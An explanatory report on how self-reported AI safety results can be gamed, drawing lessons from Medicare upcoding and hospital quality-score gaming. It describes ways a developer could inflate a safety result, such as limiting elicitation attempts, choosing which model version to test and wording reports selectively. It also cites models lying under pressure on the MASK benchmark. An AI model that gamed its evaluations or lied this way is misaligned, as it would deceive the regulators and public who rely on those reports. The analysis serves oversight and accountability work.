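# How self-reported AI safety results get gamed, and which checks can catch it

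## What do AI developers report about safety, and who checks it?

AI companies run most of the safety tests on their own models. Before releasing a model, staff at a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) check whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer networks or escape its operators' control. The company then publishes a report on the results. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have written versions of this practice into law, and in September 2026 six American companies promised the White House they would bring in outside auditors. Most of the figures in these reports still come from the companies themselves.

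Self-reported safety figures can be gamed, meaning that a choice can improve a reported figure without improving what the figure is supposed to measure. The choice may be legal and the effect unintended. Health care has had this problem for decades. American insurers and hospitals report the numbers that determine their own payments and public ratings, and economists have measured how far those numbers differ from the facts.

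### From a test run to a published sentence

A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, or tends to do it. It may be a set of exam questions on virology, a simulated network to break into, or a conversation that tempts the model to lie. The developer publishes the results with the model in a system card, which also describes the safeguards. The developer's safety framework is its published set of rules on which test results trigger which safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025, most of them under no legal duty to do so. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates models, shows what such a framework can cover, including tests, monitoring after release, outside assessors and who inside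 the company is responsible for each risk.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, provides a result simple enough to follow from one end to the other. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, tells the story on behalf of the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies and is critical of most of them. In August 2025 xAI published a framework with an unusually clear rule. It would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that puts a model under pressure to state things it otherwise treats as false. Anyone can read that rule. Only xAI knows why it settled on 50% rather than 20%, and what its unreleased models were scoring when it chose.

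A developer also chooses which version of a model to test. It has many versions, some with safeguards trained in and some without, and outsiders usually have to take its word for which one it tested. Gallagher describes a case at Google, which shipped an updated "Deep Think" mode on 12 February 2026. The mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, and later added that further tests had confirmed it was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that people had been using a new model for a week while Google cited the old model's evaluation, but outsiders have little evidence to check this.

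The staff who run the test also decide on elicitation, meaning how they try to bring out the model's full ability. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the main factors, as named in the EU's code of practice: computing time, rate limits, tools, the software around the model, extra training and the wording of prompts. Each can change the score. A model that fails a hacking task on the first attempt may succeed by the tenth, so a developer that allows only one attempt will make that model look weaker and safer. On a test like MASK, telling the model to be honest before every question could also make it look safer. The settings and transcripts stay on the company's servers unless it chooses to release them.

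Next, a grader, often another model, scores the results. Someone then discards the runs that broke down and averages the remaining scores. Whether a run broke down is a judgement call, and the final percentage doesn't show how those calls were made.

A week after publishing its limit on MASK scores, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, far over the limit. xAI explained that the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Outsiders could notice and dispute this because xAI had published both the limit and the score. Grok 4.1 Thinking later scored 49%. Nothing in Gallagher's account indicates that the test had become easier, but the score alone doesn't show whether that happened or the model had become more honest.

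The last step is wording the report. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it rated the model "High" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. According to Gallagher, OpenAI writes in the introduction to its safety report that it is "activating associated safeguards", but concedes on page 29 that its measures may not appear to meet the standard in its own framework. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous. It read the requirement for safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as applying only to models that can also work on their own for long stretches, and it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside readers, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording unambiguous, but nobody had the authority to settle the question before OpenAI released the model.

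### What a developer must report, and to whom

Four sets of rules govern these reports as of December 2026. One of them is voluntary and one is not yet in force.

| | Applies from | What the company must produce | Who receives it | Must an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Safety framework; summary of risk assessments and results with each new model; summaries on internal use | The public; for internal use, the Office of Emergency Services | No |
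| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 1 January 2027 | Nearly the same | The public; for internal use, an office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
| EU AI Act, for companies that sign the Code of Practice | 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Safety framework; a report on each model before release | The EU's AI Office; summaries for the public in some cases | Outside evaluators must test the model, with two exceptions |
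| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026; first dates 31 December 2026 | Reports from internal and external auditors | A committee of the company's own board | Yes, by an auditor the company hires, with no finishing date |

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places the main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With every new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, which can go in a system card. Catastrophic risk means roughly the risk that the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious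 injuries, or to a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. Developers must also report the results of these assessments and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, but the law doesn't require them to use such evaluators.

California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. This is the rule in SB 53 that most directly covers doctored results. Only the state's attorney general can sue over a violation, for at most $1 million each. The attorney general needs to know what the tests found to show that a summary is misleading, but SB 53 doesn't require any agency to find out. The most likely source is an employee, and the law protects employees responsible for these risks when they report a violation. Companies may also redact trade secrets and security matters from what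 they publish if they describe the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

Each company writes the framework that binds it. Lawmakers chose this approach because developers understood their systems best and rules written by officials could not have kept up. Gallagher's account of Anthropic illustrates the drawback. Anthropic had for years published detailed commitments under the name Responsible Scaling Policy. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it issued a second, less detailed document for the purposes of the law. This document defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Gallagher observes that an auditor who checked Anthropic against it would probably find the company in compliance but learn little.

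New York's law follows California's, much of it word for word. Governor Hochul signed a broader RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it, and signed the revision on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The remaining differences are small but tend towards closer state supervision. Under the amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each risk. It also needs the state office's agreement to depart from quarterly summaries on internal use, whereas in California the developer sets the alternative schedule and informs the state. The New York office may also add reporting and publication requirements by regulation. The statute itself does not require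 audits, and its examples of what the office may add do not include them.

The EU's AI Act goes further, putting safety duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act describes these duties only briefly, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives the details. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies can show they comply by following the Code, and those that don't sign it must show this by other means. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding information and access to models, begin a year later.

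The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), commits each signatory to a full assessment of systemic risk before it places a model on the market. The signatory must send its unredacted framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of confirming it. According to the law firm BCLP, it must also send the Office a report on each model before release, covering how it identified, analysed and reduced the risks. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes public summaries with "high-level descriptions" of results and safeguards, which signatories must publish only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk. At least once a year, each signatory must also assess for itself whether it has kept to its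 own framework.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code requires qualified independent evaluators to assess a model for systemic risk, unless the company has already shown that the model is comparably safe to an earlier one or cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The company makes the first judgement about whether either exception applies. When evaluators do test the model, they add a valuable second measurement to the company's own, but this does not involve going through the company's logs to check how it produced its result.

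The fourth arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is two pages long and creates no legal duty. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Later statements list xAI's parent company, SpaceX, in its place. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. President Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

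On 3 December the White House added deadlines. Each company is to set up an internal safety team and engage an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards for the controls are to be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could therefore meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on 30 December. Because the auditor's task is to assess controls, an audit could also be completed without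 anyone recomputing a score from a system card.

### Why a reassuring result pays

A reassuring result lets a developer release its model earlier, apply lighter safeguards, and look responsible to regulators and the public. Safeguards cost money and annoy customers, and an alarming result can mean months of delay while competitors release their models. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, explained why the company had given up its binding commitments. He wrote, in a passage Gallagher quotes, that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." The remark matters because Karnofsky defends the company, and he does not think it actually made unreasonable calls under that pressure.

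Despite the pressure on them, developers sometimes publish safety results that go against their own interests. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, and OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High". But outsiders cannot tell how many such results there would have been if someone with no stake in the answer had run the tests.

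Medicare Advantage, the part of the US public insurance programme for older people that private insurers run, has the same structure. The insurer reports each patient's diagnoses, and the government uses these to compute a risk score that sets how much it pays for that patient. The government normally sees only the diagnosis codes, while the insurer can also consult the medical charts. The insurer therefore holds the facts and writes the report that determines its payment, much as xAI's own rule makes a model's release depend on its MASK score. The difference is that Medicare has decades of claims, audits and court cases that show what insurers do in that position.

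AI differs from this pattern in three ways. First, Medicare Advantage covers tens of millions of patients through enough insurance plans for economists to compare insurers with one another, while the White House accord has only six signatories. Second, an insurer earns somewhat more for each diagnosis that counts towards the score, but a developer usually has to reach a pass mark, so a two-point change near that mark can decide whether a model is released even though a twenty-point change elsewhere may have no effect. Third, the most important AI tests concern harms that may not have happened yet, such as a biological attack, in which case there is no later record to compare with the report.

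## What is upcoding, and how do economists measure it?

Upcoding means recording a patient as sicker than the facts support in order to raise a payment. Medicare Advantage insurers have a reason to do this because the government pays them more for patients with more diagnoses on file. Economists rarely get to examine the patients, so they mostly measure something broader, called coding intensity. This is how many diagnoses a patient has on record, and how serious they are, compared with what the same patient would have had in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. High coding intensity can come from false diagnoses or from true ones that nobody would have recorded without the payment.

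### How a diagnosis becomes a payment

The government pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a fixed sum for each patient, whatever care the patient uses. If the sum were the same for everyone, insurers would lose money on sick people and try to avoid them. Medicare therefore uses the risk score to adjust the sum for each patient.

MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a yearly review by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes how diagnoses affect what Medicare pays an insurer. A doctor or hospital records a patient's diagnoses, and the insurer sends them to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. CMS sorts them into groups of related conditions, and each group that counts toward payment has a weight. If a patient has two stages of the same disease on record, only the more severe one counts. The patient's risk score is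 the sum of these weights and a weight for age and sex. The average patient in traditional Medicare scores 1.0. CMS multiplies the score by a base payment, which depends on the insurer's bid and on what traditional Medicare spends in the patient's county. Diagnoses from one year determine the payment for the next.

Take a woman of 67 who lives at home, has no low-income coverage and has heart disease caused by high blood pressure. CMS's table, reproduced in *2024 CMS-HCC Model Relative Factors for Continuing Enrollees*, gives her a weight of 0.330 for age and sex. Banner Health Network's *Frequent HCCs Tip Sheet* (2025), a coding guide for doctors, lists her heart disease at 0.360 if she also has heart failure and at zero if she does not. (HCC Buddy's *Acute on Chronic Heart Failure* gives the same 0.36 for another form of heart failure in 2026.) Assume a base payment of $12,000, a round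 figure chosen for the example:

- Without heart failure on record: 0.330 × $12,000 = $3,960 a year.
- With heart failure on record: (0.330 + 0.360) × $12,000 = $8,280 a year.

The added diagnosis is worth $4,320. CMS takes 5.9% off every Medicare Advantage score to allow for heavier coding, which leaves about $4,065. The insurer can collect this every year that someone records the condition. The amount is not unusual, since MedPAC puts the average for the 20 most common conditions at about $3,400 a year.

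Some of this money goes to patients as extra benefits, which puts pressure on insurers that code less. MedPAC illustrates this with three imaginary plans that cover the same people at the same cost of $900 a month each. The first has a risk score of 0.97 and can offer $15 a month in extra benefits. The second records more diagnoses, which raises its score to 1.03 and lets it offer $52. The third codes like the first but can offer $49 because its top quality rating earns it a bonus. An insurer that provides better care may therefore still lose customers to one that codes more.

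Insurers can also gain from accurate diagnoses. CMS sets the weights by using traditional Medicare data to estimate how much each condition adds to a patient's costs. Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors for procedures, so they have little reason to record every condition. If a patient's diabetes isn't recorded, the calculation attributes its costs to whatever else is on the record. This makes the weights too high, so an insurer that records every condition collects more than the government would have spent on the same patient.

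### Telling heavy coding from real illness

Risk scores alone can't show whether an insurer is upcoding, because they also depend on how sick its patients are. Between 2006 and 2011, Medicare Advantage patients had lower average scores than patients in traditional Medicare because healthier people tended to join, so a simple comparison would have suggested that insurers were not upcoding. To separate upcoding from differences in patients' health, economists look for a case in which the incentive to upcode changed but the patients did not.

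Economists developed this approach by studying hospitals. Medicare pays a hospital a set price for each stay, based on the diagnosis group the hospital assigns to the patient. In *Medicare Upcoding and Hospital Ownership* (2004), Elaine Silverman and Jonathan Skinner studied pneumonia and other respiratory infections, which fall into several groups with different prices. From 1989 to 1996, the share of these patients in the best-paid group rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that remained non-profit, 23 points at those that remained for-profit, and 37 points at those that converted to for-profit ownership. Pneumonia is unlikely to have become that much worse only at the hospitals that changed ownership. However, hospitals with new owners might have drawn different patients, and a comparison by ownership can't fully rule that out.

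Leemore Dafny's *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (2005) has a stronger design because the price change came from Medicare. Many diagnosis groups came in pairs, with a higher price for patients with complications than for those without. Until 1988, patients aged 70 or over went into the higher-priced group automatically. Medicare then dropped the age rule and recalculated the prices. The reform substantially changed the price of 43% of Medicare admissions and widened the gap within some pairs much more than others. There was no reason for patients' health to change in the same pattern, but hospitals moved patients into the "with complications" groups most where the gap had grown most. For-profit hospitals responded more strongly. Dafny found little evidence that hospitals admitted more of these patients or treated them more intensively.

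### Geruso and Layton's county test

Geruso and Layton (2015), in *Upcoding*, applied the same reasoning to private insurers. They used a change in who insured the patients, where Dafny had used a change in price. Suppose that private plans record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare would for the same person. As more people in a county join private plans, the average reported risk of the whole county should rise, although the people in it are the same. In its simplest form the relation is:

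r = r₀ + ρθ

Here r is the average reported risk score of everyone on Medicare in the county, and θ is the share of them in private plans. If all of them were in traditional Medicare, the average would be r₀. Private coding adds ρ to a person's score, so r rises with θ at the rate ρ, and the slope of the line is the coding difference.

Suppose a county has 1,000 patients whose scores would average 1.00 under traditional coding, and private plans add 0.064 to each member's score. With 200 people in private plans, the county average is 1.0128. If another 100 join, it rises to 1.0192, whether those 100 are healthy or sick. Their move changes the averages of the group they leave and the group they join, but it can change the county average only if their scores change when they switch.

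The test needs large shifts in enrolment, which a new law produced. From 2006, Medicare covered prescription drugs through private insurers, who could combine the drug benefit with a Medicare Advantage plan. The share of Medicare enrollees in private plans doubled nationally between 2005 and 2011, and it rose much faster in some counties than in others. Geruso and Layton followed 3,128 counties from 2006 to 2011, comparing each county with itself over time and removing changes that affected the whole country in a given year.

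Geruso and Layton also checked when scores rose. Scores depend on the previous year's diagnoses, so someone who joins a private plan in January has a score based on traditional Medicare's diagnoses for the first year. County averages should therefore rise a year after enrolment does if insurers' coding raises scores, but at once if private plans were growing in places where people were getting sicker. Geruso and Layton found almost no effect in the same year. A year later, a 10-point rise in the private share had raised the county's average score by 0.64 points, so private plans gave their members scores about 6.4% higher than traditional Medicare would have. By the second year the difference was 8.7%. For a real decline in health to produce a 6.4% rise across a county, 39% of all its Medicare patients would have to become diabetic.

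Geruso and Layton checked whether health had really worsened in the counties where private plans grew fastest, using figures that insurers cannot influence. The part of the score based on age and sex, which comes from Social Security records, did not change with private enrolment. Neither did death rates among people over 65, nor new cancer cases in the independent registries that cover about a quarter of that age group.

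Another objection is that a doctor who learns to code heavily for private plans may start doing the same for patients in traditional Medicare. The county's average score would then rise because of heavier coding in both programmes, and the method would overstate the difference between them. County data can't easily answer this objection, so Geruso and Layton ran a separate test in Massachusetts, where the private share had hardly changed for several years and such habits had probably already spread. They followed individuals from the insurance they had before 65 into Medicare, comparing 10,337 who chose Medicare Advantage with 34,901 who chose traditional Medicare and bought private top-up cover. The two groups' scores had moved in parallel for three years before enrolment. Afterwards, scores in the Medicare Advantage group rose by 4.7% to 5.8% more on average, and the difference reached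 about 10% by the third year. The sample covers only people in their mid-60s in one state. It also leaves out diagnoses that insurers added later from medical charts, so the true difference was probably larger.

Scores were also higher in plans with closer ties to doctors. Insurers want more diagnoses, but doctors record them and may not bother adding codes if they gain nothing from it. In health maintenance organisations, which tie patients to a network of doctors, scores were around 10% higher than in traditional Medicare. They were about 16% higher in plans owned by hospitals or doctors' groups, compared with 6% higher in all other private plans. The 6% to 16% range in the paper's abstract runs from the overall average to the figure for these provider-owned plans. Geruso and Layton call the link with ownership suggestive, because provider-owned plans may differ in other ways. The mechanism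 is plausible, though, since insurers and doctors told them that contracts often tied doctors' pay to the scores their diagnoses produced.

At 2014 enrolment, the 6.4% difference would have cost the government $10.2 billion a year if CMS had made no correction. CMS cut all scores that year, which reduced the cost to about $2.4 billion.

This measurement depends on traditional Medicare, where most of the people recording diagnoses earn nothing from them. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be results for the same models from testers with no stake in the release.

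### Where the estimates stand in 2026

MedPAC uses a simpler method that it can repeat every year. It compares the scores of patients in the two programmes who match on age, sex, low-income coverage and whether they live in an institution, assumes that matched groups are about equally ill, and attributes any remaining difference to coding. By this measure, Medicare Advantage scores were 17% higher than comparable scores in traditional Medicare in 2023 and 14% higher in 2024. MedPAC projects 10% for 2026. The fall comes mainly from V28, a new payment formula that removed or limited the weights of diagnoses that private plans recorded unusually often.

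Even after the standard 5.9% cut, risk scores in private plans in 2026 remain about 4% higher than the same patients would have in traditional Medicare, which costs the government $22 billion. Most headlines use a much larger figure, MedPAC's estimate that Medicare will pay private plans $76 billion, or 14%, more than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare. About $57 billion of that comes from favourable selection, which is unrelated to what insurers report. People who join private plans tend to cost less than their risk scores predict, even under traditional coding. Before either effect, private plans would have cost about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare, which is why the total is $76 billion. Quoting that total as the cost of upcoding overstates MedPAC's own figure for coding more than threefold.

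Coding intensity also varies widely between insurers. Among the ten largest in 2024, it ranged from about 8% below traditional Medicare to about 20% above it. CMS applies the same 5.9% cut to all of them, so it underpays the insurers that code least and lets the heaviest coders keep most of their gain.

The insurers dispute nearly all of this. Better Medicare Alliance, a group that campaigns for Medicare Advantage, cites a CMS analysis that puts the coding gap at 1.5 to 2 percentage points, compared with MedPAC's estimate of about 10. This is the most serious challenge because CMS runs the programme. Becker's *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service* (2026) reports that CMS leaders published their rival estimates early in 2026. The alliance says the estimates differ because MedPAC leaves out the new formula, V28. That is wrong for MedPAC's March report, which includes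 the first year of actual scores under V28 and projects its full effect for 2026. The meaning of the CMS figure also depends on whether it describes scores before or after the 5.9% cut. If after, the fair comparison is with MedPAC's 4%, and the two estimates differ by only about two points. If before, the cut more than cancels the coding gap, and coding no longer costs the government anything on average.

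HLC, a coalition of health-care executives, objects that MedPAC's estimates change too much to guide policy. In March MedPAC lowered its estimate of total payments for 2025 from 120% of traditional spending to 117%, and for 2024 from 122% to 118%. The objection is fair for the projections. MedPAC lowered its estimate of coding intensity for 2025 from 16% to 12%, largely because it replaced its assumptions with real data under the new formula, and its 2026 figure is still a projection. The estimates for earlier years have more support. MedPAC cites three recent studies with different methods, all of which found slightly more intense coding than it had. One of them, which followed people who switched from traditional Medicare into private plans, found a difference of 18.6% for 2021.

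Better Medicare Alliance (2026) also objects that the comparison ignores what patients get for the money, such as extra benefits and lower out-of-pocket costs. MedPAC's previous chair, Michael Chernew, and its executive director, Paul Masi, had already answered this in a passage quoted in USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC findings versus the insurance industry*. They accept that part of the extra money pays for better benefits, but their purpose is to tell Congress what it costs when someone joins a private plan. Whether the benefits are worth that cost is a separate question. The objection is also irrelevant to whether the reported diagnoses are inflated.

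MedPAC's current chair, Amol Navathe, defended the estimates to insurers at a Better Medicare Alliance forum in Washington on 22 September 2026 (Parduhn, 2026, *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event*). Earlier that month, the commission had taken up Medicare Advantage risk scores again at the first meeting of its new cycle (AAMC, 2026, *MedPAC Provides Context for Medicare Payment Policy, Reviews Part D and MA*). MedPAC and CMS disagree about how much of the gap remains under the new formula, but neither has shown that the gap was small before.

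### True diagnoses, false diagnoses and fraud

None of these estimates measures how many of the extra diagnoses are false. Laboratory data help a little. MedPAC describes a study that used test results and medical records to measure how common certain conditions were, and found that obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare. But another study found that Medicare Advantage plans reported obesity 96% more often and moderate kidney disease 56% more often. So the patients were not sicker, but this doesn't prove that insurers invented the diagnoses. Doctors in traditional Medicare may have had just as many obese patients and not recorded their obesity.

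Insurers find many of the additional diagnoses through chart reviews, in which paid staff or contractors read doctors' notes to find conditions missing from bills. In 2022 these reviews were the only source for 9 million of the conditions that counted towards scores. Each condition may be real and supported by the notes, but several lawsuits allege that insurers searched for missing diagnoses without removing wrong ones they had already submitted. Searching only for missing diagnoses inflates the total even if every addition is correct. An AI developer would bias its results in the same way if it repeated only its alarming safety tests and kept the reassuring ones as they were.

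Health risk assessments are another source. A nurse or doctor goes through a list of conditions with the patient at a yearly check-up or on a home visit arranged by the insurer. These assessments can lead to useful care, but in 2022 they produced 5.7 million diagnoses of conditions for which the patient had no other recorded treatment that year. Some of these diagnoses relied on patients' own reports, and some were of illnesses that had already passed. Chart reviews and assessments together brought insurers about $34 billion in 2023, and MedPAC attributes roughly half of all coding intensity to them.

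Software now does some of this work. In *How AI Documentation Tools Are Making Upcoding Worse*, the physician Dashevsky (2026) describes tools that listen to a consultation and write the notes, and others that search the full record for anything billable. Dashevsky draws on an analysis by the research arm of Blue Cross Blue Shield, an association of insurers with a financial interest in paying hospitals less. The analysis covers hospital bills to commercial insurers, not Medicare Advantage. Between mid-2022 and early 2025, the share of maternity stays with a recorded diagnosis of anaemia after childbirth rose from 4.0% to 12.3% at the hospitals with the fastest-rising codes. Across all the hospitals in the analysis, it rose from 6.8% to 9.3%, while transfusions, the usual treatment for serious cases, stayed at about 1%. One insurer checked the records at a large hospital system with unusually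 high figures and found that fewer than 20% of the anaemia cases met the clinical criteria. The timing fits the spread of AI tools, but it does not prove that they caused the rise. If they did, quite possibly nobody at the hospital decided to exaggerate anything, because the software can turn a passing remark into a code and the doctor may never see the final bill.

This is a large part of why most upcoding is not provable fraud. The False Claims Act, the main US law against cheating the government, applies to people who knowingly submit false claims. A true diagnosis that an insurer recorded only for the money is not a false claim. Many other diagnoses are matters of judgement. Geruso and Layton give the example of a patient whose blood sugar moves back and forth across the threshold for diabetes during the year. A doctor could defend either recording diabetes or leaving it out, but an insurer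 with a million such patients earns a great deal if doctors always record it. To prove fraud, a prosecutor has to show that particular diagnoses were false and that someone knew it, whereas the economists' methods show only that a county or an insurer has more diagnoses than it should.

MedPAC points out that auditing medical charts measures something different from coding intensity. An auditor checks whether the chart supports the diagnosis. If unsupported diagnoses are equally common in both programmes, the auditor will find errors even though coding intensity is zero. And if a nurse on a home visit carefully documents a real condition that nobody goes on to treat, the insurer will pass the audit and keep the payment.

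## How do hospitals and doctors improve a quality score without improving care?

An AI safety report is more like a hospital's quality score than an insurer's bill, because it is meant to show that something is safe enough. Hospitals publish figures such as how many patients caught an infection on the ward, died after surgery, came back within a month or waited too long in the emergency department. Money and reputations depend on these figures, and the hospital usually supplies the data itself.

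Hospitals have five main ways to improve a quality score without improving care, several of which require no false statements. They can relabel a bad event as something harmless, leave it out of the report, choose patients who are likely to do well, change the timing or category of care so that it isn't counted, or take effort away from work that nobody measures.

### Relabelling an event

Relabelling means reporting an event under a heading that doesn't count against the hospital. Since October 2008, Medicare has refused to pay for treating certain infections that patients catch in hospital. On each claim, the hospital marks whether the infection was present on admission, which usually means staff found it within 48 hours. Medicare pays if the infection is marked as present on admission; otherwise the hospital bears the cost, and the infection raises its published rate. In October 2014,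 Medicare added a penalty for hospitals with high rates.

Reviews of medical records had conflicting results on how honestly hospitals used this mark. A review of 80 records at the University of Michigan found that staff often marked hospital-acquired infections as present on admission or left them off the claim. The Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits Medicare independently of CMS, examined a few hundred records nationwide and found very little of either. Both samples were small for such a rare event.

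*Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, by Bastani, Goh and Bayati, looks for miscoding in the claims themselves. Before 2008, 26 states already required hospitals to report harmful events to the state, but the rules varied widely. The paper classes eight states as strict, including New York, Massachusetts and Florida. These states required at least two of the following: the patient's record or billing number, a detailed description of the event, and its cause. State officials could use these details to check a report against the hospital's own files. The state rules paid nothing for good results, so they gave hospitals no new financial reason to misreport.

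The authors then took a random 5% sample of Medicare patients and compared nearly a million hospital stays from 2009 and 2010. They counted two infections, one from tubes in large veins and one from urinary catheters. After adjusting for patients' health and background, they found that hospitals in strict states reported about 1.2 fewer infections on admission per 1,000 stays than hospitals elsewhere, and about 0.5 more infections caught in hospital. The obvious innocent explanations don't fit both differences:

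| If hospitals in the weakly regulated states… | Infections reported as present on admission | Infections reported as caught in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| had patients more prone to infection | more | more |
| had patients less prone to infection | fewer | fewer |
| gave worse care | no change | more |
| were slower to spot infections | fewer | more |
| relabelled hospital infections | more | fewer |
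| **Actual difference** | **more** | **fewer** |

Some states may also have written strict rules because their hospitals had an infection problem. To address this, the study predicted each state's strictness from its taxes, public spending and labour laws, which infections are unlikely to have caused. The result held when the study used this predicted strictness. This is probably the most debatable step, since states that regulate heavily may differ in other ways that affect infections.

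The published version of *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs* estimates that hospitals miscoded about 10,000 of 60,000 infections a year, or 18.5%, costing Medicare $200 million. The percentage comes from the working paper's unrounded figures for weakly regulated states, 10,817 of 58,520. The estimate is conservative in one respect, because it assumes that hospitals in strict states miscoded nothing, but it also assumes that the adjustment for patients' health left nothing out. The dollar figure is much less certain than the count, because most of it comes from about 1,560 bloodstream infections whose total cost could plausibly be anywhere from $2 million to $989 million.

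Infections may be miscoded without anyone lying, for example when a nurse doesn't tell the person who prepares the bill when an infection began. Bayati told Waikar (2019), in *Why Hospitals Underreport the Number of Patients They Infect*, that the study had not tested for intent. The study found that having a reporting system made no clear difference to miscoding by itself. Miscoding was lower only where the state required details, and requiring the patient's record number appeared to matter more than requiring a description of the event.

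Miscoding on this scale also makes the published rates less reliable for comparing hospitals. Suppose 10 patients catch an infection at one hospital, which reports all 10. At a second hospital of the same size, 14 patients catch one, but staff mark 8 of them as infected on admission and report only 6. The second hospital looks better and escapes the penalty, although its care is worse. Stanford GSB (2016) wrote in an article on the research that hospitals with higher reported rates "may actually be the better ones". A larger penalty would give the first hospital more reason to copy the second. AI developers face a similar problem if the company that tests its models most thoroughly publishes the most alarming system card.

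### Leaving it out

A hospital can also leave a bad event out of its report altogether. The estimate of 10,000 miscoded infections excludes these cases, because an infection missing from the claim cannot raise the number coded as present on admission. A hospital that seldom tests for infections will also find few of them, and can honestly report a low number.

In England, public organisations called trusts run the hospitals and ambulances of the National Health Service (NHS). In the early 2000s, the government judged trusts by whether they met its targets, including those for long waits. A trust could report fewer long waits by taking patients off its waiting list or altering the dates. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes a National Audit Office investigation that found nine trusts had "inappropriately" adjusted their lists. The changes affected nearly 6,000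 patient records, and at three trusts they had gone on for about three years or more. Some changes were made by junior staff following a mistaken procedure, while others looked deliberate. At five of the nine trusts, the changes were revealed only after pressure from outsiders.

The Audit Commission, another public auditor, followed this up in 2002 with spot checks at 41 trusts. It found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three. Counting all 19 as cheating would have overstated the number of cheating trusts about sixfold.

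Omissions are harder to audit than relabelled events. An auditor can check a sample of reported events for wrong labels, but the sample won't include an infection that nobody reported or a fall that a nursing home never wrote down. To find those, the auditor has to start from other records.

### Choosing whom to treat

Surgeons can lower their death rates by operating on healthier patients. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania started publishing both that November. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but they could use only the information in their databases, and a surgeon who has examined a patient knows more. About 2% of patients died, so one extra death could noticeably worsen a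 surgeon's rate for the year, which added to the pressure to avoid risky patients.

Deaths after bypass surgery fell, and early studies credited the report cards. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, suspected that the mix of patients had changed. They compared older Medicare patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states from 1987 to 1994. They measured how ill patients were by hospital spending on each one in the year before treatment. They also followed everyone who came to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not a surgeon operated, because surgeons can't choose who is in that group the way they can choose patients for planned bypasses.

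After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became 3.7% to 5.3% less ill relative to those in other states, but heart-attack patients did not become healthier. This fits an earlier survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. However, other surveys found little effect on doctors' decisions.

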